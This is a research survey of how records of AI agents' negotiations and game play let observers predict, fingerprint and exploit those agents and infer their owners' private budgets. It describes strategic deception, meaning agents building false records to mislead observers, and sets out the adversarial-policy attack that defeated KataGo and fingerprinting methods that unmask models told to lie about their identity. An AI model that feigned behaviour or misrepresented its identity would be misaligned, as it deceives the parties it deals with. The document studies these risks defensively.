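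The simulator's choice of the best candidate came closer to the right one as the history grew. The method also kept working when the opponent's private cost or budget changed before every negotiation, so the agent had learned how its opponent bargained and hadn't just memorized a price. But with Gemini, comparing four candidates took about 11 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as playing without simulation. Comparing ten took about 29 times as many and earned hardly any more than comparing four.

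Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a flawed simulator can distort a plan's estimated payoff. They defined the simulator's error on each turn as the largest difference between the probabilities that it and the real opponent give to any set of replies. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, a plan's simulated payoff differs from its true expected payoff by at most the sum of these errors over the opponent's remaining turns. Five turns with an error of 0.02 each could therefore distort the estimate by at most 0.1. Because the errors add up instead of compounding, a roughly accurate simulator can still be useful in a short negotiation.

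*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why this approach works. A language model that reads the rules and the history assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the paper treats these as close to what Bayes' rule would give. The result requires that the model not rule out anything the opponent might do, so it has the same weakness as a method that relies on an incomplete list of types.

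In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the history came from the agent's own earlier dealings with the same opponent. A newcomer could get similar transcripts from a published record before its first negotiation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test how well an agent learns from other parties' dealings.

### Language models are poor at randomizing

An agent can limit how well any of these methods work by using a mixed strategy, a policy that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Even a perfect opponent model can then predict only the probability of each action. In practice, language models are bad at playing mixed strategies, even though they write by sampling from a range of possible next words.

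Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two options. One player, Row, wins if the choices match, and the other, Column, wins if they differ. Foster then raised Row's prize for matching on one option, Top, to as much as four times its prize for matching on the other. Row should still choose Top exactly half the time, because Column's prizes haven't changed. If Row chose Top more often, Column could do better by always choosing the other option.

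With the largest prize, all six models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time when they could reason before answering. People make the same mistake. In a 2001 experiment with an equivalent game, 96% of them chose Top. Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every sampled reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single option. *Failure to Mix* (2025) had already reported this gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out.

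When the two prizes were equal, the models nearly always chose whichever option came first in the prompt. Foster had put each option first in half of the prompts, so the models chose Top about half the time overall, which looks random. Someone who knew the order could have predicted almost every choice.

Foster also tested the models without the game, telling them what probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, the models that reasoned before answering almost always picked the more likely option. Two of the three commercial models did so every time. The third, GPT-6 Luna, picked the less likely option in 6 of 960 answers, when following the stated probabilities would have meant picking it about 166 times.

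The models were still predictable when they could see their own past choices. Asked to choose evenly between two options ten times in a row, five of the six models came close to an even split by switching options on 80% to 99% of turns. Gemma 4 chose each option exactly five times in every one of its 48 sequences, which a fair coin would do in about a quarter of them. The counts would suggest a fair coin, but an observer who also looked at the previous choice could usually predict the next one.

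A random-number tool cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the models' actual choices from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, though, the models could decide whether to use the tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it almost every time and came close to the ideal mix. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal, and its choices became close to random. When the prizes were unequal, it used the tool only 7% of the time and stayed about as predictable as before. Foster found that an opponent could still profit from the choices of four of the six models.

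These were single decisions with imaginary money, and the prompt didn't tell the models to maximize their earnings. None of the three commercial models was its developer's strongest. Prompting can also make models less predictable. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models could randomize more when told that random play was the best strategy, although they stopped doing so against weaker opponents. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a prompting method that made a model's moves in rock-paper-scissors random enough to hold off a strong opponent. An agent's owner who knows about the problem can therefore fix much of it.

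### One policy, many copies

Unlike a person's record, which mostly describes that person, an AI agent's record also describes other agents that run on the same model. In Foster's game, two copies of a model playing Row with the same prompt made the same choice at least 83% of the time, except for Gemini 3.8 Flash in one version of the game. Players who followed the ideal strategy would have matched half the time.

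Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, found similar behavior outside competitive games. They gave people and 16 language models tasks such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and in one version rewarded them for answering differently from a partner. Two people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, while two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy changed their reasoning but barely changed the results on average.

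Observers can therefore pool records. If fifty bakeries use agents built on the same model and each has two published negotiations, a mill has a hundred to study, even though each bakery has revealed little. Sharing a model is normal, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), because making agents different costs money and loses the convenience of a standard system.

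Pooling has limits because owners give their agents different instructions. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies agreed less often when each received a different persona, and Foster expects experience with one agent to carry over to others only if their prompts and settings are comparable. A mill that pooled fifty bakeries' records could learn a shared habit, such as raising offers in equal steps, and still get each bakery's limit wrong.

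### Identifying the model

To pool records this way, an observer needs to know which agents share a model, and owners don't always say. Fingerprinting methods identify a model from its behavior. The method in *LLMmap* (2024) sends an application a fixed set of questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier. It needs eight questions, according to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), and it told 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy.

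Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) showed in *Known By Their Actions* that a website can identify the model behind a visiting agent without asking it any questions, using its clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script on each page recorded every action. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, reached 96% for the easiest model to identify, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Averaged over models and tasks, it rose from 27% after 10 recorded actions to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

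Timing was the strongest clue, including how long a model paused between actions and how much the pauses varied. Adding random delays defeated a classifier trained on normal behavior, but a classifier trained on delayed behavior recovered most of the accuracy by relying more on what the agents did. Records with precise timestamps, such as server logs, therefore reveal more than a ledger that records only the time of each block.

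Mistakes can identify a model too. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings into a software tool that rejects any formatting error. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so they tend to make mistakes on different strings. Models from the same family often make the same first error but try to repair it differently. The first error alone couldn't distinguish the small and large versions of Llama 3, but the sequence of repairs did so 93% of the time. Ten strings were enough to pick the right model out of six, all now old, with 92.8% accuracy, even though the five that weren't GPT-4o had been told to claim they were.

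An observer that has identified the model can look up published measurements of the model's habits, such as the cooperation rates above. It can also rent the same model and run as many practice negotiations as it can afford, without alerting the target.

Fingerprints are less reliable outside the conditions that produced them. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifiers fell to nearly chance level when the agents used a different harness, the software that connects a model to the browser. Training on both harnesses together brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. Classifiers can also fail to recognize that a model is new to them. Seed 2.0 Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out of training, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it as unfamiliar in three of four sets of tasks. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026)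 notes that identifying a model's family doesn't establish which version is running, and cites work in which a provider could tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

### When the past stops being a guide

All of these predictions assume that the agent will keep behaving as it has. But an agent's behavior can change when it learns from experience, its owner rewrites its instructions, or its developer replaces the model. An observer can adjust by giving recent entries more weight, but this leaves it with less evidence. If each entry counts 10% less than the one after it, even an endless record has no more weight than ten entries at full weight.

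An observer can do well without foreseeing every change. Liu and colleagues restate a classical result that, in a simple repeated game, an observer using fictitious play with some randomness added to its choices will have an average payoff that catches up with that of the best single action in hindsight, whatever the opponent does. Over *T* rounds, the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. This guarantee is of little use to someone about to negotiate with an agent for the first time, just after an update.

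When thousands of agents run on the same model, an update to it can make all their records out of date at once. The shared model also helps observers relearn how the agents behave, since they can pool the first new entries from all of them or test the new version themselves.

Even a long record leaves gaps. The bakery's agent has never bought flour during a shortage, so the mill can only guess how it would act in one from similar cases or from an estimate of what the bakery wants. The agent may also be responding to something the record leaves out. Perhaps it walked away four times because the bakery's warehouse was full, in which case 125% of its opening offer was never its limit. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when the observer doesn't know which factors drive a decision and can't reconstruct them from the history.

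An agent may also know that others are watching. Albrecht and Stone note that most methods for inferring an agent's plans assume the agent doesn't know it is being observed. A bakery that knew its negotiations were public could have its agent walk away early from a few small purchases, so that the next mill to study the record would underestimate how much the bakery would pay.

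## When can a predictable agent be exploited?

Some policies lose nothing even when every opponent knows them exactly, and in some situations an agent does better if others can see how it usually behaves. Game theory can show when predictability is harmful, harmless or helpful, but its clearest results come from simple games, poker and airport security, not from trade between AI agents.

### Exploitability

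A best response to a policy is whatever earns an opponent the most against it. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses, and every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how far below that value a best-responding opponent can push it. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, write it as

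ex(*σ*) = max over *τ* of [*v* − *u*(*σ*, *τ*)],

where *σ* is the agent's policy, *τ* is any policy the opponent might choose, *u* is the agent's average payoff and *v* is the value of the game.

In matching pennies with equal prizes, an observer wins $1 from the agent if their coins match and pays the agent $1 if they differ. In equilibrium, both choose each side half the time, and the value of the game is zero. If the agent plays heads 60% of the time, the observer's best response is to play heads every round. The observer then wins 60% of rounds and loses 40%, gaining $0.20 a round on average, so the agent's exploitability is 0.2. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin each round, the observer averages zero whatever it plays, even if the agent has published its policy and a record of a million rounds.

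The coin has to be fair in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, and even totals don't guarantee this. An agent that switched sides in 80% of rounds could still play each side equally often, but it would lose an average of $0.60 a round to an opponent who always bet on a switch.

An agent can also lose far more by failing to carry out a mix than by choosing a slightly wrong one. Playing heads 49% of the time in matching pennies has an exploitability of only 0.02, or 2 cents a round. But when *Failure to Mix* asked language models to give one of two answers 49% of the time, they gave the other answer almost every time, which would lose nearly $1 a round in the same game.

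Training may be part of why agents are predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained only to predict text are better at behaving randomly than models trained further to be useful assistants. One of its tests was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could query the model directly and so didn't need a record of its past behavior.

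### How long a record must be

A modest bias takes many rounds to confirm. Consider a standard two-sided test that would wrongly flag a fair agent 5% of the time and would detect a 60% preference for heads 80% of the time. It needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194 rounds.

The 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed, so a 55% preference takes about 783 rounds to detect. Foster collected 1,440 choices per condition from each of three models to have about an 88% chance of detecting a gap of that size, after allowing for running several tests at once. Strong preferences take far fewer rounds to detect. Nine rounds would expose a 95% preference about 93% of the time, and all six of Foster's models had a preference at least that strong when the prize was largest.

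An observer that had to gather 194 rounds by playing fairly would pass up about $39 in winnings, and few trading partners meet that often. With a shared record, the observer can read 194 rounds that other people played and exploit the agent's bias from its own first round. If many agents run on the same model, the observer can also combine their shorter records.

The observer can profit before it has proof, though. Suppose it has seen only 11 rounds and bets on whichever side came up more often. It will pick the right side about 75% of the time and gain about $0.10 a round on average, half of what it would earn if it knew the right side. A longer record would make it less likely to bet on the wrong side.

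Real records are harder to use than a list of coin tosses. In poker, for example, a player can raise with a strong hand or as a bluff, and the record may never show which. Ganzfried (2025) writes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that opponent modeling has so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

### Where the guarantee stops

An equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game only when there are two players and the game is zero-sum. In driving, which isn't zero-sum, everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right, but a driver who follows one among people who follow the other will crash. With three or more players, two who coordinate may also be able to hurt a third, because equilibrium only rules out gains from one player changing its policy alone.

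The guarantee doesn't cover most trade, because the bakery and the mill both gain from a sale. Randomness also wouldn't solve the bakery's main problem, which is that the mill learned the most the bakery would pay. More random offers could make that limit harder to estimate, but the limit would stay the same.

### When it pays to be known

Outside zero-sum games, an agent can profit from having its policy known. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which one player chooses between *a* and *b* while the other chooses between *c* and *d*. The first player always earns 1 more from *a* than from *b*. If both move at once, it therefore plays *a*, the other plays *c*, and the first player gets 1. If the first player instead publicly commits to tossing a fair coin between *a* and *b*, the other does equally well with *c* or *d*, and if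 it chooses *d*, the first player averages 2.5.

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds. Security planners use these games because attackers often watch a site before striking. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two systems built on this idea. ARMOR schedules road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS assigns armed marshals to flights.

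Suppose a company has one guard for two warehouses, North and South, and a thief plans to break into one of them. He gets nothing if he picks the guarded warehouse. Otherwise, he takes goods worth $30,000 from North or $10,000 from South. A break-in costs the company $10,000 at South and $60,000 at North, where the thief would also wreck machinery. The company picks the guard's location at random each night, and the thief has watched long enough to know how likely the guard is to be at each warehouse.

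| Share of nights guard is at North | Thief's average take at North | Thief's average take at South | Thief chooses | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $15,000 | $5,000 | North | $30,000 |
| 70% | $9,000 | $7,000 | North | $18,000 |
| 76% | $7,200 | $7,600 | South | $7,600 |
| 100% | $0 | $10,000 | South | $10,000 |

The company does best when the guard spends just over 75% of its time at North, where the thief starts to prefer South. The company wants the thief to know this schedule, because a thief who hadn't watched the guard and assumed it split its time evenly would go to North and cost the company $14,400 on average. If both sides knew the stakes but the thief couldn't watch, he would sometimes try North in equilibrium, and the company would lose about $8,600.

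Randomizing works only because the thief knows the odds but not where the guard is tonight. If he could find out, he would always pick the unguarded warehouse, and the 76% schedule would cost the company $22,000 on average, more than leaving the guard at North every night. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) derives the same result for computer networks. If attackers can see the current setup before they act, randomizing can't do better than the best fixed setup. A blockchain agent whose orders wait in a public pool has this problem no matter how random its policy is.

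Commitment also can't influence an attacker who doesn't observe it. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) notes that many attackers do little surveillance, and that some defenses, such as plainclothes police, are hard to observe. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this often doesn't matter to the defender, because in a broad class of security games the best schedule to commit to is also an equilibrium schedule when the attacker can't watch. The result does not hold when an attacker can hit several targets at once. That case may be more relevant to AI agents, because an adversary that can read a whole ledger can act against many of them together.

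The bakery could also use commitment to get a lower price. Suppose its record showed its agent walking away from every price above $450 a tonne, although flour is worth $500 a tonne to the bakery. A mill that believed the record would do better to accept $450 than to hold out for more. But to make the record believable, the bakery would have to turn down some flour priced between $450 and $500 that it would otherwise have been glad to buy.

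### The exploiter's own risk

To exploit an opponent, a player usually has to depart from its own equilibrium strategy. The observer who plays heads every round earns $0.20 a round from the biased agent, but would lose five times as much, $1 a round, if the agent noticed and switched to tails.

Johanson and colleagues measured this risk in two-player Texas Hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes. They recorded how seven poker programs played, built a model of each program by counting its actions, and computed an approximate best response to each model. They then played each response against all seven programs and an eighth that played close to equilibrium. The table gives results for four of the seven, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750.

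| Program modeled | Best response, against that program | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

Best responses won heavily against the program they were built for but often lost to others. For example, every best response built for a different program lost to A60, even though A60 was a weak program that the near-equilibrium player beat by 93.

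The restricted columns show results for the restricted Nash response, a more cautious method that Johanson and colleagues introduced. It finds the best policy against an opponent that follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever would hurt the agent most. Setting *p* to 0 gives an equilibrium policy, and setting it to 1 gives a full best response. They proved that this policy earns as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable. For the table, they chose *p* to keep exploitability near 100. The restricted responses gave up much of the profit against the weakest programs, but their average was close to the near-equilibrium player's 56, and they beat the programs they targeted by more than it did.

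Restricted responses also lost less of their winnings when the opponent changed slightly. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 earned 75, about 30% less than the 106 earned by the best response to S1239 itself. The corresponding restricted responses earned 105 and 111. An observer whose target has just had a minor update would therefore probably do better to rely only partly on its old model of the target.

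The models typically needed 5 million poker hands, though 1 million gave reasonable results. To get varied situations, Johanson and colleagues had each program play an opponent that called and raised at random. Modeling a program from its games against itself or a strong opponent took considerably more hands. A public record of an agent's routine deals may also lack variety, so an adversary would need more of them to model the agent.

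Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe a stricter aim called safe exploitation, in which a player tries to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing itself at least the value of the game on average. Nobody can compute an exact equilibrium in large games, so their version instead guarantees the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the player already has. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) relaxes the guarantee for the same reason, and warns that existing methods are often vulnerable to modeling errors and deceptive opponents.

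*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a player that checks its own exploitability. The player starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts its opponent's actions. When the frequency of an action clearly differs from equilibrium play, the player builds a cautious model of the opponent and computes a restricted response. Before using that response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the response if the amount exceeds a set limit.

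Li and Huang tested their method in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for exact calculation, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 flawed opponents, it gained 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800-hand matches. A player that knew each opponent's policy perfectly would have gained 1.169. Another method, which played a full best response half the time, gained slightly more, 0.227, but a perfect opponent could have won up to 2.04 chips per hand from it.

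Playing safely also slowed the player down. It needed about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent took an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. A single ordinary test would need only about 30 observations, but this player monitored 30 frequencies at once, checked them repeatedly and acted only on large gaps. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made isolated blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter. The player gained nothing from them because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely in 800 hands. It learned only from its own matches, and a shared record of the same opponents' games against others could have supplied the missing examples.

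These safety guarantees apply to zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea behind restricted responses to games with more players or partly shared interests. Damer and Gini propose a method for two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Their method weighs confidence in a prediction against the worst loss a player will tolerate. Either approach would suit a negotiating agent better than a poker strategy would, but the agent would still have to decide how far to trust the record.

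### Feigned behavior

An agent that knows others will read its record can put misleading behavior in it. Li and Huang tested an opponent that displayed a strong bias, then switched to the best response once their player had adapted to that bias. Over the match, their player lost 0.009 chips per hand with the budget in force and 1.25 without it. People have used similar deception against trading bots.

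An agent can also deceive without suddenly changing its behavior. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies a leader that learns what its follower wants by watching it. The follower gains by consistently imitating a follower with different preferences. This directly threatens observers who choose among known types of agent, because the imitator's record does fit one of the types. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that in several versions of this problem, the follower can always compute the best or nearly best false preferences to imitate.

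The warehouse example shows how much this could be worth. Suppose the company doesn't know what the thief wants and has to infer it from his past break-ins. He robs only South for a while, as though its goods were worth $30,000 to him and North's only $10,000. If the company believes this, its best plan is to guard North on just over a quarter of nights, say 26%. The thief can then expect $22,200 from North, almost three times the $7,600 he could expect when the company knew his real preferences. The company's average loss rises from $7,600 to $44,400. The thief has to pass up richer targets while he builds the false record. An agent in a market would also have to give up some profit, so feigning is most profitable when a few small deals can influence a much larger one.

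### Weaknesses that ordinary play hides

An agent with a strong record can still be exploitable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

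The attacker lost to amateurs at Go, but it beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, which KataGo did not predict. Human experts learned to win the same way. A record of KataGo's normal games would probably not have revealed the flaw, since sensible opponents seldom create such positions. The researchers found it by training the attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo and running KataGo's network on any position they chose. An adversary that identifies an agent's underlying model and rents that model has some of the same advantages, although it may not know the agent's instructions.

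Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defenses:

- **Training on positions from the attack.** The defended KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After further training, which used 8% of the computing power spent on the defense, the attacker won 92% of games. A separate attack tricked KataGo into giving away two stones and won 91%, though it did less well when KataGo searched more deeply.
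- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** The final version still lost 42% of games to the last attacker, even when it used 65,536 search steps per move. A newly trained attacker won 81% against it at 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096.
- **A different kind of neural network.** A new program based on a vision transformer lost 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

Go programs were easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but each defended program lost to a newly trained attacker. This shows that fixing a known weakness can leave close variants of it exploitable, and that average skill is a poor guide to worst-case performance. The results are two to four years old and cover only Go, so they don't show how easily a current language-model agent would lose money.

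### Knowing the other side and bargaining well

A correct opponent model doesn't help an agent that doesn't know how to act on it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, color and warranty, and each had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per condition, and the team repeated them with DeepSeek-R1.

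Negotiators mostly did not benefit from knowing the other side's priorities. Scores ran from 0, the point at which a party would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, its average score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's loss is slightly smaller than the 95% margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal also rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller was informed. When only the buyer was informed, its score rose by just 0.016.

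The models had understood the information. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers' written reasoning identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy. Informed sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer, without asking for enough in return. On average, the final price differed by no more than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior and deals where the buyer did. Instructing both sides to pair every concession with a demand didn't make the deals more efficient, and more negotiations failed.

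This seems to conflict with the experiments by Liu and colleagues, whose agents did profit from past negotiations. Those agents may have done better because they first tested their messages on a simulated opponent, while Cosentino and colleagues' agents had to turn their knowledge into a plan without such testing. If so, an attacker could overcome much of this limitation by adding software around an ordinary model.

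Whether an adversary can exploit what it knows also depends on the type of information. A list of priorities is useful only to a negotiator that can coordinate trades across several terms. A walk-away point is easier to use, since the mill in the flour example only had to refuse every offer below the bakery's limit. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test what happens when one side knows the other's walk-away point.

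Across 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price followed the first price anyone proposed much more closely than it followed either side's priorities. An opponent might exploit this pattern without knowing anything about the principal. If the opening price does influence the final price, a seller could gain simply by naming a high price first.

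## What does an agent's record reveal about the person it acts for?

The mill studied the bakery's agent to learn the most the bakery would pay for flour. Much of what an agent does depends on its principal's budget, tastes, health or job, so a record of the agent's behavior is partly a record of the principal. Long before AI agents, economists worked out how sellers could use a record of a buyer's past purchases. Recent experiments suggest that an agent's offers, clicks and recommendations can also reveal personal facts, although nearly all of them use invented people.

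### Pricing by purchase history

Suppose a publisher sells a market report in January and an updated one in February. Half of its buyers value each report at $100 and the other half at $60, and extra copies cost nothing. If the publisher can't tell buyers apart, it earns the most by charging everyone $60. It then earns $120 a month from one buyer of each kind, compared with $100 if it charged $100 and sold only one copy.

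A publisher that keeps records can instead charge $100 in January and see who buys. Those buyers evidently value the report at $100 or more, so the publisher charges them $100 again in February and offers everyone else the February report for $60. The table shows the results for both months.

| Situation | High-value buyer pays | Low-value buyer pays | Publisher earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records, $60 each month | $120 | $120 | $240 |
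| Records, buyer ignores February | $200 | $60 | $260 |
| Records, buyer plans for February | $60 | $60 | $120 |

If the high-value buyer thinks only about January, it pays $80 more than it would without records. A buyer that plans ahead skips the January report, passes for a low-value buyer, and gets the February report for $40 less than it is worth. To persuade this buyer to purchase in January, the publisher would have to charge no more than $60, so that the buyer gains at least as much as it would by waiting. But low-value buyers would also buy at that price, so the publisher would learn nothing from a January purchase.

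Buyers hold back when they expect that revealing a high valuation will raise the prices they are charged later, so some worthwhile trades never happen. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from planned economies, where a factory that beat its production target could expect a higher target the next year, so managers held output down.

Acquisti and Varian (2005) analyzed this kind of pricing in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*. In their simplest model, a monopolist that can commit to its prices in advance gains nothing by basing them on past purchases, because rational customers anticipate what it will do. It can gain if enough customers fail to look ahead, or if it can offer returning customers a better service. In the publisher example, the publisher gains from using purchase records only if more than six in seven high-value buyers don't think ahead to February.

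People may well overlook how a purchase today could raise the prices they pay later, and an AI agent could easily do the same. An agent told to get today's report at the best price has no reason to consider what the purchase will cost its owner next month. The owner would have to tell it that future prices matter and which sellers can see its history.

Sharing the record makes the problem worse. If a different publisher sells the February report, it gains from seeing January's sales records, while the January publisher loses the customers who hold back from buying. A seller might therefore want to keep its sales private to protect itself as well as its customers.

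### Recovering a budget from offers

As in the flour example, a sequence of offers can reveal a buyer's limit, which a purchase alone does not. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. A cryptographic proof hides the budget from the insurer, but the insurer still sees the agent offer $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The increases shrink from $250 to $100. If they kept shrinking in the same proportion, the offers would level off at about $3,017, so the insurer could guess the budget almost exactly.

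Rani models a buyer's offers with the formula

*o*(*t*) = *o*₁ + (*θ* − *o*₁) × (*t*/*T*)ᵅ,

where *o*₁ is the opening offer, *θ* is the budget, *t* is the current round and *T* is the last one. The exponent *α* controls the pace. When *α* is 1, the offers rise in a straight line, and when it is larger, the agent concedes slowly at first and faster near the end.

An observer who knows the other values can solve for the budget:

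*θ* = *o*₁ + (*o*(*t*) − *o*₁) / (*t*/*T*)ᵅ.

If an agent raises its offers along a straight line, opening at $2,000 and reaching $2,500 halfway through, its budget is $2,000 + $500/0.5 = $3,000. If *α* were 2, the same two offers would imply a budget of $4,000. A third offer would distinguish the two cases, because a quarter of the way through, the agent would have offered $2,250 in the first and $2,125 in the second. The observer also needs to know the deadline, which it might learn from earlier negotiations. If a negotiation runs to the last round, the observer can skip this calculation because the final offer is the budget.

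To hide the budget, Rani adds a random amount to each offer. The random amounts come from a normal distribution with standard deviation

*σ*(*t*) = *σ*ₘₐₓ × (1 − *t*/*T*)ᵝ,

so the noise is largest at the start and fades as the deadline approaches. A larger *β* makes it fade faster. A final check cuts any offer above the budget back down to the budget.

Rani tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets spread evenly between $2,000 and $8,000. Three standard machine-learning programs learned to estimate budgets from offers, and an estimate counted as correct if it was within $300 of the true budget, or 5% of the range. Without noise, 82% to 83% of estimates were correct. With noise added to the offers, accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. Always guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time, so the noisy offers still revealed much about the budgets.

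The next table gives results from separate runs with different amounts of noise, except for the top row, which comes from the main test.

| Peak noise (*σ*ₘₐₓ) | Average accuracy of attackers | Final price as share of budget | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.05 | 68.5% | 88.9% | 93.2% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| 0.25 | 41.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
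| 0.50 | 30.0% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| 1.00 | 26.5% | 95.4% | 90.5% |

In this experiment, adding noise for privacy left the buyer worse off. With a budget of $5,000, the agent would pay about $4,450 without noise and $4,770 with the most noise, and it would fail to reach a deal about three times as often. Rani treats the third column, which reflects the higher price, as a measure of utility and reports that noise slightly improves it.

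Rani generated the negotiations from the same formula that the attackers were trying to reverse, so the attackers' high accuracy mainly shows that this formula is easy to reverse. A language-model agent may concede less regularly, or it may bargain in a way that reveals its limit even faster.

The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much a secret can affect what an observer sees. For any two similar budgets *θ* and *θ*′, and any set *S* of possible offer sequences, it requires that

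P(*S* given *θ*) ≤ eᵋ × P(*S* given *θ*′) + *δ*.

When *ε* and *δ* are small, an observer can learn little about the true budget from the offers. Rani's proof assumes that the final check uses a public ceiling above the budget. In the experiments, the check used the budget itself, so an agent whose offers keep stopping at $3,000 reveals the budget. Rani acknowledges this gap and recommends a public ceiling for real use.

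Even with a public ceiling, the guarantee would be very weak at the tested settings. Rani's formula adds 1/*σ* to *ε* in each round. The main test had three rounds, with noise of at most 0.25 in the first two and 0.05 in the last, so *ε* was at least 4 + 4 + 20 = 28. The guarantee would then allow a sequence of offers to be over a trillion times more likely under one budget than under a similar one. The measured drop in accuracy is better evidence that the method works.

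The drop might be smaller against a determined attacker, because the three programs had trained only on offers without noise. Rani also tested a program that adapted to the noise, and its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 32.5% for the same kind of program without adaptation. This was not a demanding test, because two of the programs that hadn't adapted were more accurate than the one that had.

Rani also leaves open what happens when an observer links several negotiations by the same agent, which a shared record allows. If the budget stays the same and the noise is independent each time, averaging twenty negotiations cuts the random error to about 22% of its size in a single negotiation. Adding fresh noise to every negotiation therefore protects a one-time buyer much better than a regular one.

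### Choices that reveal personal facts

An agent can also reveal information about its user by choosing the option that suits them best. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured this with agents that browse the web. In one task, a user asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union and not to tell any website their personal details. The agent then signs the user up for a community event on another site, where it can register them through the union, through another organization, or without one. Every option completes the registration. Agents that had read the union's records chose the union in 90.3% of sessions, so the event site could record the user's membership.

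The study covered 20 kinds of secret, six models and 9,760 sessions. Agents that held a secret picked the matching option 61.1% of the time. Agents that held a different secret picked that option only 1.2% of the time, and the researchers shuffled the options in every session, so a preference for particular options or positions can't explain the result. Agents that had not visited the first site chose the neutral option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for those that had.

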